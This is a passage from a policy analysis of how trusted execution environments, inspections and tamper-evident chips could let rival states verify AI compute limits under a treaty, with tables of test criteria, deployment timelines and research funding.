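The overview gives TEEs no essential role, but Harack and colleagues see two uses for them. A's GPUs could produce a second set of commitments, alongside those from the network, so that A would have to falsify both. TEEs could also keep A's model and B's tests apart inside the neutral data centre. They suit this second use particularly well because the cheapest attacks on them need private access to the machine, which neither state would have in a building that both guard. The TEE would mainly have to resist software attacks, which it was designed to do.

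### Starting from commercial services

Gloria Z places more hope in the market for private AI services, whose code, public logs, security audits and repairs governments could reuse for a treaty. They would not have to persuade anyone to install new devices, and researchers are already reporting flaws that might otherwise be discovered only after a treaty was in force.

There are signs that this could spread. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, to run AI safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. They also list Huawei among the chip designers that have built or announced a version of the technology. An agreement that included China would need Chinese chips to have it, although a feature that has only been announced still has to be built and tested.

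Gloria Z concedes that companies have little commercial incentive to protect a machine against a state that owns it. According to the overview, rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to defend against foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". More sales will not change that incentive unless some customers ask for stronger hardware and are willing to pay for it.

Under this plan the TEE would provide most of the evidence, so the evidence would be only as reliable as the TEE. That is not enough for a limit that A has a strong reason to break. It could be enough for a company showing a regulator which model it runs, or for two states exchanging voluntary reports to gain experience, because a false report in those cases would be embarrassing but would not give anyone a strategic advantage.

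### What the choice depends on

| Approach | Time needed | Chips that both states must trust | Inspectors | Rules it suits best | Role for today's TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerators | Six to eight years or more | The accelerators | At factories; few at data centres | Almost any, including rules on small-scale use | Rehearsal |
| Inspected sites with several layers | Soon for interviews and whistleblowers; longer for devices | None completely, if the layers are independent | Regular visits | Limits on work that needs thousands of chips for months | One layer of several |
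| Re-running samples | Months, according to its supporters | None | Constant guarding and some inspections | Approved models and uses, starting with inference | Extra commitments, and isolation in a shared building |
| Commercial services | Available now | The makers' chips and keys | None | Voluntary promises and company audits | The main evidence |

If the states wanted an agreement within two years, new accelerators would come too late. The states would have to combine guarded sites with samples that each side re-runs, and use TEEs to make cheating harder. These measures fit together because the same guards could protect the GPUs and the taps. If the states had a decade, they could develop new chips at the same time, but that would not be a reason to postpone the inspections.

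How much tamper resistance an agreement needs also depends heavily on its rule. Baker and colleagues set out to verify work that uses thousands of chips for several months, where an error of a few per cent may not matter. A ban on any run above 10²⁴ operations is far stricter, since even a small number of GPUs could break it. A rule about what people may use a model for is harder to verify in another way, because B has to know what the requests contained. The overview therefore calls for evidence that identifies every calculation a model makes. If the rule only requires a building to be switched off, a power meter might be enough.

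A refusal to admit inspectors is probably the hardest obstacle to negotiate. If A won't let anyone guard or examine its machines, B can use neither the layered plan nor the taps, and must choose between commercial TEEs that A can defeat cheaply and new chips that do not exist yet. A state that wants its rival to accept limits on AI therefore has a practical reason to offer access to its own data centres first.

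## Research and tests needed before states could rely on these chips

Nobody has shown that today's GPUs meet any of the six conditions when a state holds the machines. Some of the missing research would take a few months on a rack of existing servers, but some requires chips that nobody has designed yet. O'Gara and colleagues argue that this research can't wait until governments know which rules they want, because changes to chips take so long to reach production. They say researchers should prepare tools that governments can later decide whether to use.

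### What would count as success

State A and State B should agree on pass marks before testing starts. Otherwise A could dismiss a serious failure as a minor flaw, and B could keep raising the standard. The table gives one possible set for A's data centre of 10,000 GPUs.

| Condition | Result that would count as success | How to test it | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolation from other software | Attackers who control the host cannot read or alter protected work, and leaks stay below an agreed speed | Repeat the known Rowhammer, driver and timing attacks with confidential computing on | Drivers and firmware; new silicon if bit flips get through |
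| 2. Memory safe from the machine's holder | The CPU rejects every altered or outdated value, and repeated values look different each time | Repeat the four interposer attacks on new CPUs | New silicon |
| 3. Opening fails or leaves a trace | Inspectors find an agreed share of opened GPUs, with few false alarms over years of use | Mix opened and untouched GPUs, run them at full power, and don't tell the inspectors which is which | Enclosures and inspections; new packages for stronger protection |
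| 4. Reports concern this machine and this work, now | B's software rejects borrowed reports, diverted connections and unapproved settings | Search a formal model of the protocol for attacks, then stage them on real servers | Firmware and procedure |
| 5. Honest keys and silicon | B can trace each key to a chip that its inspectors saw, and sampling finds planted changes | Plant changes in chips made on a current process and have outsiders look for them | Factory procedure; new silicon for an open root of trust |
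| 6. No significant hidden computing | B's accounts miss less than 0.3% of the site's capacity | Hide known amounts of training in a working data centre | Sensors and procedure; new silicon for meters on the chip |

The tests for condition 1 could start immediately. A university with an H100 and a supported CPU could test whether some of the published attacks still work when confidential computing is turned on.

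Other tests depend on each other. B cannot pass condition 4 while A can steal the CPU's signing key through an interposer, no matter how good the attestation software is. Fixing the CPU's memory should therefore come early. That fix would give A more reason to open the GPU's package, so work on enclosures shouldn't wait for it.

### Which problems have known fixes

Some problems have solutions whose drawbacks are mostly slower performance, greater memory use or higher cost. Counters and hash trees would restore the CPU's ability to detect when its memory contents have been replaced with an older copy. Reproducible builds, complete measurements and better-tested attestation software would take developers' time but no new research.

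Gloria Z puts most TEE flaws in this group, including physical attacks and side channels, and expects years of adversarial testing to build confidence. She points out that many known vulnerabilities don't prove that the whole approach is broken. Her view fits interposer attacks, whose remedies cryptographers already understand, but it is too optimistic about a state opening a GPU's package, because there is no tested defence against that to improve.

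Other fixes need the chipmakers' cooperation, because outsiders can only test the existing design. NVIDIA would have to explain the 1,042 register fields that the host can still read, let both states examine its closed software, and add the CPU's identity to the GPU's report.

Makers would also have to build in some of the defences against probing. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining physically unclonable functions, open designs and chip imaging with a technique called masking. A masked circuit never handles a secret bit s directly. It splits the bit into d random-looking shares:

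s = s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ … ⊕ s_d

Masking splits a secret value into d random shares, so someone who probes the chip and reads all but one of them learns nothing about the secret. But multiplying masked values takes roughly d² times as many operations, or about nine times as many with three shares. A small root of trust could handle the extra computation, but a GPU's thousands of arithmetic cores could not. Masking would therefore protect the keys much better than the model's weights.

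Chip makers need a reason to do this work. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that the US government promise chip firms access to export markets if they add specified security features. That would cost little public money. But Chinese buyers might suspect that a feature required by the US government was a backdoor, as in the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip.

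The remaining problems have no accepted solution. Gloria Z includes two of them, namely limiting undeclared computing and trusting the makers to create and certify keys. Another is proving that a finished chip contains no malicious changes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences for chip design and manufacturing, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several.

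Ansari rates proposed mechanisms from 1 (a concept) to 9 (a working system), on a scale adapted from engineers' readiness levels. Meters on the chip get only 2 or 3. He finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. More money would help, but nobody can promise to solve these problems by a particular date.

### Attacking the chips before an agreement does

CNAS recommends that the US government pay outsiders to attack AI chips, starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the chips' hardware security. This would be a good start, but CNAS is mainly concerned with enforcing export controls and wants a US agency to run the programme. The results might persuade Washington to rely on an American chip in China, but would be much less convincing to Beijing.

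Existing certification would not fill the gap either. A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a defined cryptographic module and does not establish that a GPU's report is true. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, is closer to what B needs, because evaluators rate an attack by the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and access it requires. But the maker normally pays the laboratory and defines the product and threats under evaluation. If NVIDIA left sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, a certificate could be correct without giving B any evidence that the chip resists them.

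A credible test would let testers try those attacks. Suppose five independent teams each got 60 GPUs, matching servers, the design documents and 18 months. At $30,000 per GPU, the 300 GPUs would cost $9 million. The teams should be free to destroy the GPUs, since A could do the same in secret.

Even if all five teams failed, the result would be fairly weak evidence. If each team had the same chance p of success, the largest p still plausible at 95% confidence would satisfy:

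(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If five independent teams all fail to break a chip, the chance that a similar team would succeed could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. It would take 29 such failures to bring that upper bound below 10%, and a state could spend far more than any of these teams. The organisers of the tests should therefore find out how much a successful attack would cost, as well as whether one exists.

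They should also keep testing after the first success. Suppose a team spends $5 million learning to extract a key from one GPU, and then $20,000 on each further GPU. Extracting keys from 100 GPUs would cost:

$5,000,000 + 100 × $20,000 = $7,000,000

If the test stopped at the first key, B might conclude that each key costs $5 million and that A could never afford a hundred. The teams should therefore record their hours, spending and ruined chips for each GPU they attack.

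Both states should have their own teams try to break the chips, but neither should rely much on what the other's team says it found. Suppose state A runs the chips and state B uses their attestation reports to check A's compliance. If A's team found a way to forge those reports, A might prefer to keep it secret for later use. B's team has a better reason to look for the same flaw, because forged reports would deceive B. A's team could concentrate on ways for B to steal A's model weights. Independent teams that published their results would give both states some shared evidence.

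Publishing a flaw is harder when no update can fix it. The organisers could give both governments the full details at once, and tell the public which guarantee failed, on which chips, and how much the attack cost. Keeping the whole result secret would leave other countries relying on chips that the two governments knew were unsafe.

The test should also include B's own staff and software. Gloria Z writes that as an attacker she would first look for carelessness in verification, such as ignored revocations or signature checks that don't verify anything. The organisers could slip revoked certificates and outdated firmware into routine reports and see whether B notices.

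### Rehearsing the inspections

Arms-control researchers have tested procedures as well as devices. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes two American information barriers for examining warheads. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, while TRIS used custom hardware for one narrow comparison. Both are useful models for checking a sample of A's work, but checking a GPU would require a far larger system.

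Britain and Norway went further and rehearsed a whole inspection. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they reversed their real roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon and Britain playing a state without nuclear weapons that inspected the process. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon's nuclear material, so they could practise access, escorts and custody without exposing a real warhead.

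Two states, A and B, could run a similar exercise with a few hundred GPUs. They would use a public model in place of A's secret one, so a leak would do no harm. In some rounds A's team would run the data centre honestly, and in others it would hide a training run, swap a GPU or open a sealed server. B's inspectors would not know which rounds were honest. The states could switch roles halfway through and count the missed violations and false accusations.

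Such an exercise could also show whether the inspections would be acceptable to the states. The overview notes that a device can leak one bit each time it deliberately causes a fault, so the states need to agree on how many faults to tolerate. They could measure how often faults normally occur during the exercise, before an agreement is at stake.

But a rehearsal between allies could make the process look easier than it would be between rivals. Britain and Norway trusted each other, and their teams wanted their exercise to succeed. Allies could help find practical mistakes, but only a later rehearsal between rivals could show how rivals would behave when an alarm went off.

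### What AI changes

AI models are helping both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster. Gloria Z expects AI to raise the level of security TEEs need and to speed up the work of reaching it. Chip makers could use them to search their drivers and firmware for flaws before release, and each state could search the approved software again with its own models.

Finding flaws faster would not help B much if the two states still took months to approve each patch. AI might find ten other serious flaws while the states were reviewing one patch, so they would need an emergency approval procedure with a deadline. A would also have the easier task, because it needs only one usable flaw that B has missed.

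Machine-checked proofs could help B more. Such a proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property, written so that software can check every step. These proofs used to take a lot of expert work. Proving that seL4, a small operating-system core, meets its specification took about 20 person-years. AI models can now do much of this work.

This suits two rivals because neither has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since each can check it with a much simpler program on its own computers. But they have to agree on what should be proved. A proof that GPU firmware cannot crash with a memory error would be valuable, but B would need different proofs to know that the firmware checks every signature and never releases a key.

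The main limit of a proof about software is that it depends on the hardware working correctly. It normally assumes that memory returns the last value written and that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. DDRop breaks the first assumption, and a voltage fault breaks the second, so an attacker could defeat firmware that has no bugs. Proofs can also cover the design of an open root of trust, but they don't show that the factory built that design.

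### How long new chips would take

Ansari takes the estimate of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip meters from the January 2024 CNAS study. CNAS applied that estimate more broadly, to the work leading firms would need to do to make AI chips secure enough for governance. Ansari also attributes the estimate of four more years for deployment to the same authors.

That estimate assumes that chip makers do the work themselves and can extend features their chips already have. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a commentary on these timelines, points out that small outside groups have so far done most of the work on tamper protection. It also reports that the full CNAS study allows four to eight years for complete tamper-proofing. The shorter estimate therefore probably applies to chips that inspectors still visit, not to chips that must resist tampering by a state without inspections.

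The commentary subtracts a year from the longer estimate to account for progress since 2024, and adds three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centres. The table shows what each estimate would mean if serious work began in January 2027.

| Goal | Development | Deployment | Widely in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More secure chips, according to CNAS and Ansari | 18 months to 4 years | 4 years | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |
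| Fully tamper-proof chips, according to the commentary | 3 to 7 years | 3 to 5 years | 2033 to 2039 |
| Tamper-evident equipment added to existing servers, according to the commentary | 3 to 8 years in total | Included | 2030 to 2035 |

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for FlexHEG is similar to the first row. Aarne also worked on the CNAS report, so the similarity is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. Nobody has yet taken a sealed, high-power GPU through development and mass production, so all these figures are informed guesses. AI might shorten the design work, but engineers would still have to manufacture the chips and find out how their enclosures age.

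New firmware can close some holes in chips already in data centres and improve their attestation reports, but it cannot add counters to a CPU's memory encryption or replace a GPU's permanent boot code. These chips will become a smaller share of the world's computing as makers sell new ones, but their absolute number matters for a strict limit. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 old GPUs could do 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

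A and B would therefore have to guard the old GPUs, add seals and monitoring equipment, or scrap them. CNAS suggests introducing protection in stages, starting with firmware updates, then tamper-evident chips, and finally tamper-proof ones. This would work for a treaty only if its rules relied on the chips no more than the protection at each stage justified, so a firmware update in 2027 would not be enough reason to remove the guards.

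### Who is paying for the work

Publicly announced funding has been small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists grants expected to total $4.1 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson. The recommended grants included $1.34 million for two projects at the security company Earendil, $1.23 million for Amodo Design and $461,000 for TamperSec. Universities and research institutes were to share about $1 million. The fund warned that some grants might not go ahead.

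All of that money would buy fewer than half of the 300 GPUs in the attack test. Progress also seems to have slowed since then. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that no FlexHEG projects were active when it was published, although TamperSec and Earendil were still developing physical protection. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers money for related research and prioritizes designs that check and enforce rules locally or without a central authority.

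ARIA, the British agency that commissioned the 2025 FlexHEG reports, has a much larger budget. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme, but its purpose is to help AI agents deal with each other securely. About £2–3 million of that, or 4–6%, is for a research centre on security rooted in physical properties. Tamper-resistant hardware is one of the centre's possible topics, and the example given is a sensor, which is far smaller and runs far cooler than a GPU.

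The programme also has an initial prize pool of £8 million for contests between AI agents, and lets teams enter purely as attackers. A similar contest for chips would cost more to run because each team would need hardware to destroy. Separately, ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists an active project called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", led by Edoardo Manino and Mirco Giacobbe.

No public programme appears to be paying for independent attacks on sealed data-centre GPUs at full power, and chip buyers have little reason to fund them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect the most distinctive advantages of such guarantees to be in international governance, so governments are the natural ones to pay for this testing. The 300 GPUs for the attack test would cost about 3% as much as the 10,000 in A's data centre.
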